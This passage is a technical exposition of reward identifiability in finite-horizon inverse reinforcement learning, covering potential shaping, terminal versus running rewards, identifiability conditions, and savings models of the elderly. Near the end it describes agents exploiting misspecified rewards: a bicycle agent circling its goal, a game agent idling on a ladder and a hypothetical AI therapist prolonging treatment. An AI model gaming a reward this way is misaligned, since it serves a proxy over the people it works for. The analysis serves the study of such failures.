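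The agent in the last row passes the test, although its rewards change. The trip becomes steadily less attractive as the agent gets older, and the observer wrongly infers that the far site pays 3.5 instead of 3. An agent with constant rewards of 1, −2 and 3.5 would make the same choices, so no amount of data on these choices could reveal the error. The change is a potential shaping of the time-dependent kind described above. Passing the test shows that some constant reward could have produced the behaviour, but the observer needs another reason to believe that the reward was constant.

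### When the lifetimes are enough

The two-site example is easy to invert because an agent can stay at the near site for as long as it likes. Cao and colleagues work out what an environment needs in general. Their argument starts at the last decision, where

$$r(s,a) = V_1(s) + \lambda \ln \pi_1(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s').$$

The observer knows every term on the right except $V_1(s)$, so the $nm$ unknown rewards reduce to $n$ unknown values, one per state. The observer has to infer these values from choices at longer lifetimes.

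Suppose the agent starts in state $s_0$ with $T$ decisions. Take any sequence of actions it might follow. By applying the equations one step at a time along that sequence, we can write $V_T(s_0)$ as a weighted sum of the unknown values $V_1(s)$ plus a number that the observer can calculate from the policy. The weight on each state is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to be there under those actions. The full list of weights is the vector

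$$w(a_0, a_1, \dots) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, e_{s_0}^{\top} P_{a_0} P_{a_1} \cdots P_{a_{t-1}},$$

where $e_{s_0}^{\top}$ is a row of zeros with a one in the place of $s_0$, and $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. The term for $t = 0$ is just $e_{s_0}^{\top}$. Whichever actions we follow, the sum has to come to the same $V_T(s_0)$. Two sequences that spend different amounts of time in different states therefore give the observer an equation that links the unknown values.

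Two conditions make these equations sufficient. Full access means that an agent choosing at random has some chance of being in any given state at its last decision:

$$\Pr(S_{T-1} = s' \mid S_0 = s_0) > 0 \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

Without full access, the observer would not see how the agent behaves at its last decision in some states. Full action rank means that $n$ of the vectors $w$ are linearly independent, so none of those $n$ is a weighted sum of the others. If both conditions hold and some time-homogeneous reward fits the policy, that reward is unique up to a constant. The constant remains undetermined because $V_T(s_0)$ is unknown. If the environment has full access but not full action rank, rewards that differ by more than a constant fit the policy equally well.

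In the two-site example with $T$ decisions, staying throughout gives the vector $(T, 0)$ and travelling immediately gives $(1, T-1)$. These vectors are independent once $T$ is at least 2, when the agent can also be at either site for its last decision. This agrees with the direct calculation.

For environments without chance, Cao and colleagues give horizons that are always long enough. If the agent can stay where it starts and can reach every state within $d$ steps, then $d + 1$ decisions are enough. If it cannot stay but can return to its starting state in either $R$ or $R'$ steps, where $R$ and $R'$ have no common factor, then $d + RR'$ decisions are enough. A long enough horizon also exists whenever the agent can get from any state to any other and the lengths of all its round trips, taken together, have no common factor.

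One of their examples has three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. It can return to A in two steps through B or in three through C and B, and it can reach either other state from A in one step, so the formula gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 decisions.

Without discounting, five decisions are enough for this agent. The paths A-B-A-B-A, A-B-A-C-B and A-C-B-A-C visit A, B and C (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) times, and these counts are linearly independent. Four decisions are too few because the only possible paths, A-B-A-B, A-B-A-C and A-C-B-A, each visit A exactly twice. Raising the reward at A would add the same amount to each path's total, so no choice would change.

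The difficulty with four decisions arises partly because the agent is never at A with three decisions left. Its choice there would show how A compares with C, because going to B would bring it back to A for its last decision, while going to C would bring it to B. What the observer can learn may depend as much on which remaining lifetimes the agent has when it faces a choice as on how many of them the observer sees.

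Some environments leave the reward ambiguous at every horizon. Cao and colleagues prove that full access at some horizon is necessary by going through the ways it can fail. The agent may be unable to reach a state. It may leave its starting state at once and never return, so the observer can add any constant to the rewards there. Or the environment may be periodic, so the agent moves through groups of states in a fixed rotation.

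In the periodic case, for example, suppose a worker spends every day at one of two jobs and every night in one of two lodgings. Her choices can show which job and which lodging she prefers, but not whether she likes her days better than her nights, because nothing she does changes how many of each she has. A longer life doesn't help, because the days and nights keep alternating. In the general proof, adding $c$ to every reward in one group of states and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the next leaves behaviour unchanged.

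### From preferences over whole lives to single rewards

Kim and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between learning how much an agent prefers one trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) to another and learning the reward for each action in each state. They call an environment weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the preferences over trajectories from the same starting state, and strongly identifiable if it also determines the individual rewards up to a constant.

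If the environment is deterministic and has a single starting state, the observer always learns the preferences over trajectories. A soft-optimal agent with $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With two decisions in the two-site example, the total reward is 2 for staying twice, −1 for staying and then travelling, and 1 for travelling at once. The agent follows these trajectories 70.5, 3.5 and 26 per cent of the time. The logarithm of 70.5/26 is about 1, which is the difference in total reward between staying twice and travelling at once.

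To get individual rewards from the totals, we list how often each trajectory uses each combination of state and action. Staying twice uses "stay at the near site" twice. Staying and then travelling uses "stay at the near site" once and "travel" once. Travelling and then staying uses "travel" once and "stay at the far site" once. These three lists of counts are linearly independent, so the totals determine the three rewards. With a horizon of one decision, the far site would never appear in the lists, and the observer would learn nothing about it.

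Kim and colleagues turn this into a condition on the environment. There must be some number of steps after which the agent could be using any combination of state and action. The condition fails if the agent can reach some combinations only after an even number of steps and others only after an odd number. If the environment involves no chance and the agent can get from any combination to any other, the condition is necessary and sufficient for strong identifiability at some horizon. It is then equivalent to the lengths of the possible round trips having no common factor greater than 1, which a computer can check in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

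The two-site example doesn't allow a return from the far site, so their condition is sufficient but not necessary here. An agent whose first decision is to stay could be using any of the three combinations two steps later. Their general guarantee therefore starts at five decisions, but the direct inversion shows that two are enough.

Kim and colleagues describe a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values by watching it in a maze with cheese, traps and the scent of females. They advise giving the mouse the option to stay where it is, because staying is a round trip of length one, which shares no factor greater than one with any other length. The advice assumes that the mouse plans for a fixed end and knows when it will come. If the task never ended, the mouse's policy would not vary with time, and one unknown per state would remain.

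Random transitions can make even an agent's preferences over whole trajectories impossible to infer from its choices. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to each state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The agent's actions don't affect where it goes, so it chooses among them uniformly at random, as it would if every state had the same reward.

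Cao and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring that, in every state, the agent has at least as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states. The observer can then take a weighted combination of the equations for different actions to get the equation that a deterministic move to any one of those next states would have given. Horizons that are long enough when transitions are deterministic are therefore also long enough when they are random.

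### Checking a particular environment

These conditions can be tedious to verify, because full action rank involves every sequence of actions the agent might take, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives a quicker way to check, which also handles chance without a special condition on the actions.

Their method uses the equations for a time-homogeneous reward directly. The soft maximum makes the value of a state a complicated function of the rewards, but if the observer treats the values as separate unknowns, every equation is linear in the rewards and values, with the logarithms of the observed probabilities on the right side. Shehab and colleagues leave out the terminal reward, but a known one would only change the equations for the last decision. The observer uses only the states that the agent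 can reach at each time and checks whether the system has a solution. A solution exists exactly when some time-homogeneous reward would make the observed policy soft-optimal. For the two-site example, this means checking that $d(k+1) - d(k) + \ln(1 + e^{d(k)})$ is the same at every $k$.

A researcher can use the same equations to test whether the reward is identifiable, by replacing the right side with zeros and finding every solution. The reward parts of these solutions are all the changes to a reward that leave the policy unaltered. If the only such changes are constants, the environment is strongly identifiable. The answer doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so the researcher can check an experiment's design before collecting any data.

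Shehab and colleagues tried this on a 5-by-5 grid with a horizon of 15. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent ends up at random in a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The full system has at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns, which a computer can handle easily. Checking full action rank directly would mean considering 4^14, or about 270 million, action sequences.

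The open grid is strongly identifiable from any starting cell. Cao and colleagues' condition on the set of actions cannot establish this, because the agent has four actions but can land in five places from a cell in the middle. Their condition is sufficient for identifiability but not necessary.

When Shehab and colleagues removed the possibility of staying in the same cell, the grid was no longer strongly identifiable. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move then takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. It spends a fixed number of steps on each colour whatever it does, so an observer cannot tell whether it prefers black cells to white ones. In the open grid, the agent occasionally fails to move by chance, which breaks this alternation and makes its preferences recoverable.

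Two versions of the grid with some cells blocked were also not strongly identifiable. In one, the agent started inside a strip that it could leave but not re-enter, and the rewards in the strip were ambiguous. In the other, an agent starting in the bottom left corner could only move up along the left edge until it had passed a wall, and the rewards along the wall were ambiguous. The agent passes through each cell along the wall once whatever it tries to do, so adding the same amount to all the rewards in one of those cells gives it no reason to act differently.

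An observer who knows more about the form of the reward may still be able to recover it. Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks, a burger restaurant and a charging station, in the grid with the wall, and assumed that the reward depended only on the agent's distance from each. The reward was then identifiable for all four placements they present. In three of them even the constant was recoverable, because no combination of the two distances is the same in every cell. If the landmarks were in opposite corners, the distances would add up to 8 in every cell, and the constant could not be recovered. These results depend on the assumption about distances. If the agent also cared about something else along the wall, an observer could not learn this from its choices there.

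*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives another way to find what remains undetermined when rewards are built from known features like this. A common IRL method searches for the feature weights that minimise a loss function. The loss is flat in exactly the directions in which changing the weights leaves the agent's behaviour the same, and these directions do not depend on the true weights.

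### Testing for a constant reward with limited data

If an observer knew the agent's exact choice probabilities, even a small departure from a constant reward would make the linear system unsolvable. But real observers only have estimates, which won't fit the system perfectly even when the agent's rewards are constant. An observer therefore has to allow some margin of error, and a generous margin can hide real changes in the rewards.

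*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* measured how much this matters, again in a 5 by 5 grid, but with a horizon of 50 and a fifth action for staying put. The researchers gave the agent a reward that changed at five random times. They then used an algorithm that works backward from the end of the agent's life, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the choices in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest number of reward changes that can explain the policy.

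Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. With estimated policies, averaged over ten different reward functions, it found the following:

| Recorded trajectories | Changes found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

These numbers are partly due to the researchers' cautious confidence level of 99.99 per cent. Some of the changes were also fairly small. The rewards started between 0 and 1, and each change added a random amount to every reward, up to a limit that ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. Even so, 200,000 trajectories give an average of 8,000 visits to each cell at each step, far more than most studies of people or animals could collect. The test tends to find too few changes because it selects the simplest explanation that the data do not rule out, so an observer with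 200,000 trajectories would have concluded that the agent's reward changed about once, when it had changed five times.

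## Separating preferences about the final state from rewards along the way

The observer in these calculations already knew the terminal reward, but observers often want to infer it. A woman who declines the training course every year until she retires may dislike the course, or she may not mind it much but want to end her career in her present job, among people she has known for decades. In the two-site example, dislike of the course would be a low reward for travelling, and attachment to the old job would be a terminal reward at the near site. Her choices alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, however many remaining lifetimes the record covers.

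### Why any terminal reward can fit

Take any function $p$ of the state and change both rewards as follows:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p(s') - p(s), \qquad g'(s) = g(s) - p(s).$$

The agent makes the same choices under the new rewards at every remaining lifetime. To see why, start at the end, where the new value of each state is $g(s) - p(s)$, or the old value minus $p(s)$. Suppose the same holds with $k-1$ decisions left. Then

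$$Q'_k(s,a) = r'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V_{k-1}(s') - p(s')\big] = Q_k(s,a) - p(s).$$

Every action in state $s$ loses the same amount, $p(s)$, so a perfect optimiser ranks the actions as before and a soft-optimal agent chooses each action with the same probability as before. The value of the state also falls by $p(s)$, so the same argument applies to the next lifetime.

Since $p$ doesn't depend on the time left, a time-homogeneous running reward stays time-homogeneous. Setting $p$ to the difference between the true terminal reward and the observer's guess replaces the true terminal reward with the guess. So whatever terminal reward the observer guesses, some time-homogeneous running reward fits the behaviour perfectly. If the environment meets the conditions of Cao and colleagues, the guess then determines that running reward up to a constant.

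In the two-site example, if $p$ is −1 at the near site and 0 at the far site, the reward for ending at the near site rises from 0 to 1, the reward for travelling rises from −2 to −1, and the other rewards don't change. With $k$ decisions left, the total reward rises by 1 whether the agent stays throughout (from $k$ to $k + 1$) or travels at once (from $3k - 5$ to $3k - 4$).

The log-odds of travelling at the last decision are

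$$d(1) = r_{\text{travel}} - r_{\text{near}} + g(\text{far}) - g(\text{near}) = -3.$$

Longer lifetimes add only that the far site pays 2 more per step than the near site, because the equation for that difference doesn't contain the terminal reward. The observer knows the sum on the right but not how it divides. If staying pays 1 and the far site pays 3, all four of these agents travel 5, 26, 66 and 83 per cent of the time with one, two, three and four decisions left:

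| Reward for travelling | Terminal reward at the near site | Terminal reward at the far site |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| −12 | 0 | 10 |

The agent in the last row strongly dislikes the journey but badly wants to finish at the far site. The agent in the third row finds travelling as pleasant as staying, but wants to finish where it started.

If the observer knows the running rewards, the ambiguity disappears, and even a perfect optimiser's choices reveal something about the terminal reward. Suppose that each step earns 1 for staying at the near site, −2 for travelling and 3 for staying at the far site, where the terminal reward is zero. Suppose also that the agent stays with two decisions left but travels with three. With two left, staying throughout yields $2 + g(\text{near})$ and travelling at once yields 1, so $g(\text{near})$ is at least −1. With three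 left, staying throughout yields $3 + g(\text{near})$ and travelling at once yields 4, so $g(\text{near})$ is at most 1. If the agent instead stayed with three decisions left and travelled with four, $g(\text{near})$ would lie between 1 and 3. The width of the interval is always 2, the far site's advantage per step. A soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities determine $g(\text{near})$ exactly, because its log-odds of travelling at the last decision are $-3 - g(\text{near})$.

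### Potential shaping and the end of an episode

The change of rewards above is a form of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a safe way to help a machine learn faster. Designers often want to reward progress as well as success, but a careless bonus can change what the machine learns to do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal without ever finishing. Ng and colleagues' bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state, so the cyclist would be penalized for moving away again.

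*Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of lecture notes, proves the finite-horizon result for potential shaping by backward induction and attributes a similar result to Porteus in 1975, before the technique had that name. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse, that potential shaping is the only bonus that preserves the best policies under all transition probabilities. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this remains true even if the bonus has to work for only a much smaller set of transition probabilities. In a single known environment, a perfect optimiser's choices leave further ambiguity about its rewards, because slightly lowering the rewards for actions it never takes would not change those choices.

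A designer who adds this bonus to the running reward and leaves the terminal reward alone can change the agent's choices. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the bonuses over an episode of $N$ steps. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can influence where it ends but not where it started. In Grześ's example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With the bonus included, the state with no reward is better for any discount factor above 10/99. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whichever state ends the episode, which has the same effect as subtracting $p$ from the terminal reward.

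In the two-site example, raising the reward for travelling from −2 to −1 while keeping the terminal reward fixed increases the probability that the agent travels at its last decision from 5 to 12 per cent. Knowing the terminal reward therefore helps the observer a great deal, because it rules out every potential that differs between states.

### Assumptions about the rewards

An observer may assume that the terminal reward is zero. Whether or not this is true, the fit will be perfect, and so will predictions for agents with longer or shorter lives in the same environment. If the assumption is false, however, predictions can be wrong when the rule for where agents end changes. Suppose the agent's true rewards are −1 for travelling and 1 for ending at the near site, and a new rule sends every agent to the far site when time runs out. The agent's last choice no longer affects where it ends,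 so it chooses to travel 12 per cent of the time. The observer, who has inferred a reward of −2 for travelling, predicts 5 per cent.

Another possible assumption is that the running reward depends on the state alone. The agent then receives the same running reward at its last decision whatever it does, so its choice can reflect only where each action leads:

$$\lambda \ln \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, g(s').$$

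The last decision thus gives differences in terminal reward. Cao and colleagues study rewards of this kind, which they call action-independent, mainly for tasks that never end. They call two states linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If the environment is deterministic, the observer can recover an action-independent reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The equation above shows that the same links let an observer compare terminal rewards if the agent sometimes makes its last decision in the states that create those links.

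The two sites are linked, since an agent at the near site can be at either site one step later. But the assumption is false here, because the reward is 1 for staying and −2 for travelling. An observer who made it anyway would infer a reward of 1 for both and a reward of 3 for ending at the near site (third row of the table). These inferred rewards would fit the behaviour perfectly at every remaining lifetime, but the observer would have mistaken a dislike of the journey for a preference for ending at the near site. Under the rule that sends everyone to the far site, the observer would predict that half of the agents travel at their last decision, when only 5 per cent would.

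In larger environments, the data can sometimes reveal this mistake. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, Cao and colleagues' test for an action-independent reward has $nm$ equations in only $n$ unknowns, so most policies fail it. For example, if two routes led to the far site and the agent clearly preferred one, no action-independent reward could explain the preference.

### Comparing agents with the same rewards

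Observing a second agent can help if it has the same preferences but plans under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents can be enough when both are soft-optimal and the task never ends. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, each policy leaves one unknown value per state, so two policies leave $2n$ unknowns. Both agents have the same reward for each combination of state and action, so equating the two expressions for it gives $nm$ equations.

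Let the agents have discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and transition probabilities $P$ and $\tilde P$. Their situations are value-distinguishing if, for any functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ of the state,

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when at least one of the functions is constant. Each side is the change that shaping would make to the reward inferred from one agent. The condition therefore says that no real change of this sort could fool the observer in both cases at once. If it holds, any reward that fits both agents is unique up to a constant.

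Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. A matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank $2n - 1$. When the agents share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, this reduces to a condition on the transition probabilities alone. An action-independent reward is identifiable from one agent exactly when the same condition holds.

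The idea also applies when the end is fixed. A second agent in the two-site example has $\gamma = 0.5$. If the reward for travelling is −2 and there is no terminal reward, its log-odds of travelling at the last decision are −3, as before. If the reward for travelling is −1 and the reward for ending at the near site is 1, the terminal reward counts half. The log-odds are then $-1 - (1 + 0.5) = -2.5$, so the agent would travel 8 per cent of the time instead of 5.

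Two discount factors are enough here even if each agent has its own unknown terminal reward. For an agent that doesn't discount, offsetting a change in terminal reward with a change in the reward for travelling leaves the far site's advantage at 2. For the agent with $\gamma = 0.5$, each unit of terminal reward the observer adds at the near site raises the inferred reward for staying by half a unit, so the far site's inferred advantage falls by half a unit. Only one value of the terminal reward makes that advantage equal the 2 inferred from the other agent.

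The observer has to know both discount factors, which should differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to redundant, errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. With discount factors of 1 and 0.99 and a shared terminal reward, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two last-decision log-odds would change the inferred terminal reward by one unit.

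A different environment can separate terminal rewards from rewards along the way, just as a different discount factor can. Suppose that, for some agents, the trip fails half the time and leaves them at the near site. At the last decision, an agent with a reward of −2 for travelling still has log-odds of −3. An agent with a reward of −1 for travelling and a terminal reward of 1 at the near site has log-odds of −2.5, because it now keeps half of the terminal reward, on average, when it tries to leave.

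This works only if an attempt carries the same penalty whether or not it succeeds. If the penalty applies only on arrival, and a failed attempt earns a reward of 1 as staying does, both agents have log-odds of −1.5 and the ambiguity returns. Ng and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the present state and action. Their shaping preserves the best policies under any transition probabilities, so changing the environment can't reveal it. Cao and colleagues note that letting the reward depend on the next state adds nothing when the environment is fixed, because the observer can average over where the action leads. When the environment changes, that average changes too, and whether the reward depends on the next state becomes a substantive assumption about the agent.

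Some preferences remain hidden however many agents the observer compares. Rolland and colleagues consider variables that evolve on their own, such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market. If tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, the observer can't infer from an agent's choices how much it enjoys sunshine. This may matter little for prediction, and they give conditions under which a partly identified reward still leads to the right policy in a new environment.

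Comparing two groups whose terminal rewards differ in a known way is not enough to separate terminal rewards from rewards along the way. Suppose one group receives an extra terminal reward of 1 at the near site and the groups are otherwise alike. If the reward for travelling is −2 and there is no other terminal reward, the log-odds at the last decision are −3 without the extra reward and −4 with it. They are also −3 and −4 if the reward for travelling is −1 and both groups have a further terminal reward of 1 at the near site. This happens because, in the general formula, subtracting $p$ from both groups' terminal rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged.

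The comparison does reveal the noise parameter. An extra reward of 1 lowers the log-odds by $1/\lambda$, so a fall of half a unit would mean that $\lambda$ is 2. To learn the terminal reward, the observer needs groups whose terminal rewards differ by a known proportion. If one group's terminal reward is half of the other's, the same $p$ can be right for both only if it is zero. In the extreme case, the final state makes no difference to one group. The observer can infer the running rewards from that group's choices, and then the terminal reward from the other group's choices.

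### Actions that end the process

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options while looking ahead. In many of these models, one option ends the process, as when a worker retires. Bajari, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model*, study such terminating actions when the process also has a fixed end. They give conditions under which choices identify how much people discount the future. They prove that, under certain conditions, choices also identify the reward for every action, without assuming the reward for one of them.

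A small example shows how a terminating action can help. Each year a worker either works, which pays $c$, or retires for good, which pays $b$ once. If she is still working when time runs out, she receives $g$. Let $q_k$ be her probability of retiring with $k$ decisions left and $\ell_k$ the log-odds of working. With $\lambda = 1$, the softmax rule gives the value of being at work as $b - \ln q_k$, so

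$$\ell_1 = c - b + \gamma g, \qquad \ell_k = c - b + \gamma\,(b - \ln q_{k-1}) \quad \text{for } k \geq 2.$$

Subtracting the equation for two decisions from the one for three removes all the rewards:

$$\gamma = \frac{\ell_3 - \ell_2}{\ln q_1 - \ln q_2}.$$

Suppose that she retires 73.1 per cent of the time with one decision left, 25.3 per cent with two and 11.5 per cent with three. The formula then gives a discount factor of about 0.9. The noise parameter cancels from the ratio, so its value doesn't affect this result. The formula assumes that retiring pays the same lump sum whenever she does it. The equivalent assumption doesn't hold for travelling in the two-site example, because an agent that leaves earlier collects more at the far site.

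If the observer knows that $g$ is zero, the difference between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ gives $b = 2$, and $\ell_1$ then gives $c = 1$. These are the actual amounts, with no undetermined constant, because retiring early shortens the time over which a constant would accumulate. But if $g$ is unknown, the amounts are ambiguous again. A worker who gets 1.1 for working, 3 for retiring and 1 for still being at work at the end would make the same choices in every year. The observer can infer the worker's patience from the terminating action whatever the terminal reward is, but the inferred amounts still depend on what the observer assumes about that reward.

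### Savings, bequests and the cost of old age

The savings of retired people raise a similar question. In the life cycle model, a standard economic model of saving, people build up wealth while they work and spend it after they retire. But *Differential Mortality, Uncertain Medical Expenditures, and the Savings Decisions of the Elderly*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that many old people keep large savings until very late in life. They may want to leave money to their heirs, which would be a terminal reward that depends on their wealth at death. Or they may fear large medical bills, in which case the savings are for needs that arise while they are still alive.

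A retired man can spend some money now, for a reward of 1, or keep it. If he keeps it, there is a 25 per cent chance that he will need it to pay for care before he dies. Otherwise it goes to his heirs. If he values the care at 4.8 and the inheritance at nothing, keeping the money is worth $0.25 \times 4.8 = 1.2$. If he values the care at nothing and the inheritance at 1.6, keeping it is worth $0.75 \times 1.6 = 1.2$. With $\lambda = 1$, he keeps it 55 per cent of the time in both cases.

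Observing people with a different chance of needing care could distinguish the two motives. If the chance were 50 per cent, someone who saved for care would keep the money 80 per cent of the time, and someone who saved for heirs would keep it 45 per cent of the time. This again compares two environments, whose transition probabilities differ here because of health risk. The comparison assumes that people at high and low risk otherwise want the same things.

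In *Why do the Elderly Save?*, De Nardi, French and Jones (2009) modeled retired single people in the United States, including both motives and letting medical expenses and life expectancy differ from person to person. They fitted the model to a survey of the oldest Americans, the Assets and Health Dynamics of the Oldest Old, using the method of simulated moments. This method looks for parameters that make simulated people resemble the real ones in chosen respects. Out-of-pocket medical expenses rose quickly with both age and permanent income. De Nardi and colleagues concluded that, for many old people, the risk of living long and needing expensive care was a more important reason to save than the wish to leave a bequest.

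Earlier researchers had also tried to explain old people's savings by medical risk. According to the NBER summary, they predicted that people would spend down their wealth after age 70 much faster than the data showed. Someone who trusted those predictions might have attributed the unexplained savings to a desire to leave bequests.

Later figures help show why the medical explanation could be so important. In *Medical Spending of the US Elderly*, De Nardi, French and colleagues used a survey of people on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and found that medical expenses more than double between the ages of 70 and 90. The top tenth of spenders accounted for 52 per cent of spending in any one year, and people with very high expenses were likely to have them again. A retired person therefore faces a risk of high expenses that lies mostly in the future and could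 last for years.

De Nardi and colleagues' conclusion does not apply equally to rich and poor. The published version of their savings study says medical risk is a key reason many people with higher incomes save. Public programmes such as Medicaid, which covers people with little money, explain why the poorest hold few assets. Richer people face higher out-of-pocket medical expenses, but they may also care more about leaving money behind. If so, both motives differ between rich and poor, and the estimated split between saving for medical expenses and saving for bequests depends more heavily on how each motive is modelled.

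Models of saving commonly avoid part of the ambiguity by assuming that people get pleasure from consumption but not from wealth itself. Shaping the reward by a function of wealth would usually violate this assumption, because the reward for the same consumption would then depend on how much money the person had. The assumption seems reasonable, but it fails for someone who feels safer with money in the bank, and an observer could mistake that comfort for a wish to leave a bequest.

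The split matters for policy because the retired man would behave the same way before a reform whether he was saving for care or for his heirs, but could behave differently after it. Suppose the state begins to pay for all care, so that any money he keeps will go to his heirs. He would now keep it 27 per cent of the time if he had been saving for care, and 65 per cent of the time if he had been saving for his heirs.

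### Mistaking value for reward

Failing to separate final-state preferences from rewards along the way correctly can do much more harm when someone uses the inferred reward to train a machine. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and chose them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first treats vegetables as rewarding in themselves, when their value to Alice comes from the later rewards they lead to.

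Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong in an example with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, an intermediate state has a reward of −1, and the goal has a large reward $M$. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching the intermediate state. There it can stay or move to the goal, which returns it to the common state. The task never ends, and the measure of success is the average reward per step.

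With $M = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 1.95 per step, although it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 10 because it leads to the goal. Moving on then yields about 2.06 per step under the designer's rewards, and staying at the intermediate state yields 10. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

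Far smaller errors have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, after any shift and positive rescaling, it equals

$$(1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_*,$$

where $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward. With the numbers above, the intermediate state has a value about 195 higher than the common state. A $\beta$ of 0.016 is then enough to keep the agent at the intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ produce this outcome.

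The theorem covers only this environment, and they acknowledge that real errors are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. They expect problems when the agent can visit the truly rewarding states only rarely but can return to a valuable, unrewarding state as often as it likes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps having a patient resist a compulsion for a minute but never builds up to the longer periods that would cure the patient and end the therapy.

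Such errors can arise from a common way of learning rewards. Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning*, lecture notes for a Stanford course, that people compare pairs of short sequences of behaviour, and the learning method assumes they count only the rewards within each sequence. Under that assumption, a robot that moves towards a treasure without reaching it is no better than one that moves away, but people are likely to prefer the robot that gets closer. In effect, they give the last state of each sequence a terminal reward equal to its value, while the method assumes a terminal reward of zero.

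Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, and compare single moves from the same state in enough combinations to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The method goes wrong here because it can assign rewards only to states. If it could assign them to moves, it could fit the same comparisons with $r(s) + V_*(s') - V_*(s)$, which is potential shaping. An agent that stayed at the intermediate state would then gain nothing from that state's high value, because the two value terms would cancel. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and others on a closely related reward, the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one. It preserves the best policies when it is exact, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in tests.

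Van Roy describes an alternative in which the observer learns the reward and value function together and scores each sequence by its rewards plus the value of its last state. Adding shaping based on $p$ to the rewards and subtracting $p$ from the values lowers each score by $p$ at the sequence's first state. The original ambiguity therefore remains when people compare two sequences that start in the same state, but if the sequences start in different states, people's answers can reveal $p$ up to a constant. An agent's own behaviour never contains such a comparison, because the agent can choose only among the actions available in its current state.

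## Estimating rewards from data when the horizon is known or unknown

The calculations so far mostly started from exact choice probabilities. A real observer must estimate the rewards from a limited number of records. If the records include how many decisions the agent had left at each choice, standard methods need only small changes. Often the records don't include this, and the observer must also assume or estimate the horizon.

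### Searching for rewards with a clock

Ziebart (2010) developed maximum causal entropy IRL in his thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and looks for weights that would make a soft-optimal agent act, on average, as the recorded agents did. With a fixed end and $\lambda = 1$, the search goes as follows.

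1. Guess the weights $\theta$.
2. Work backward from the end. Starting from $V_0 = g$, compute the action values, the soft maximum and the policy $\pi_k$ for every $k$ from 1 to $T$, and store all $T$ policies.
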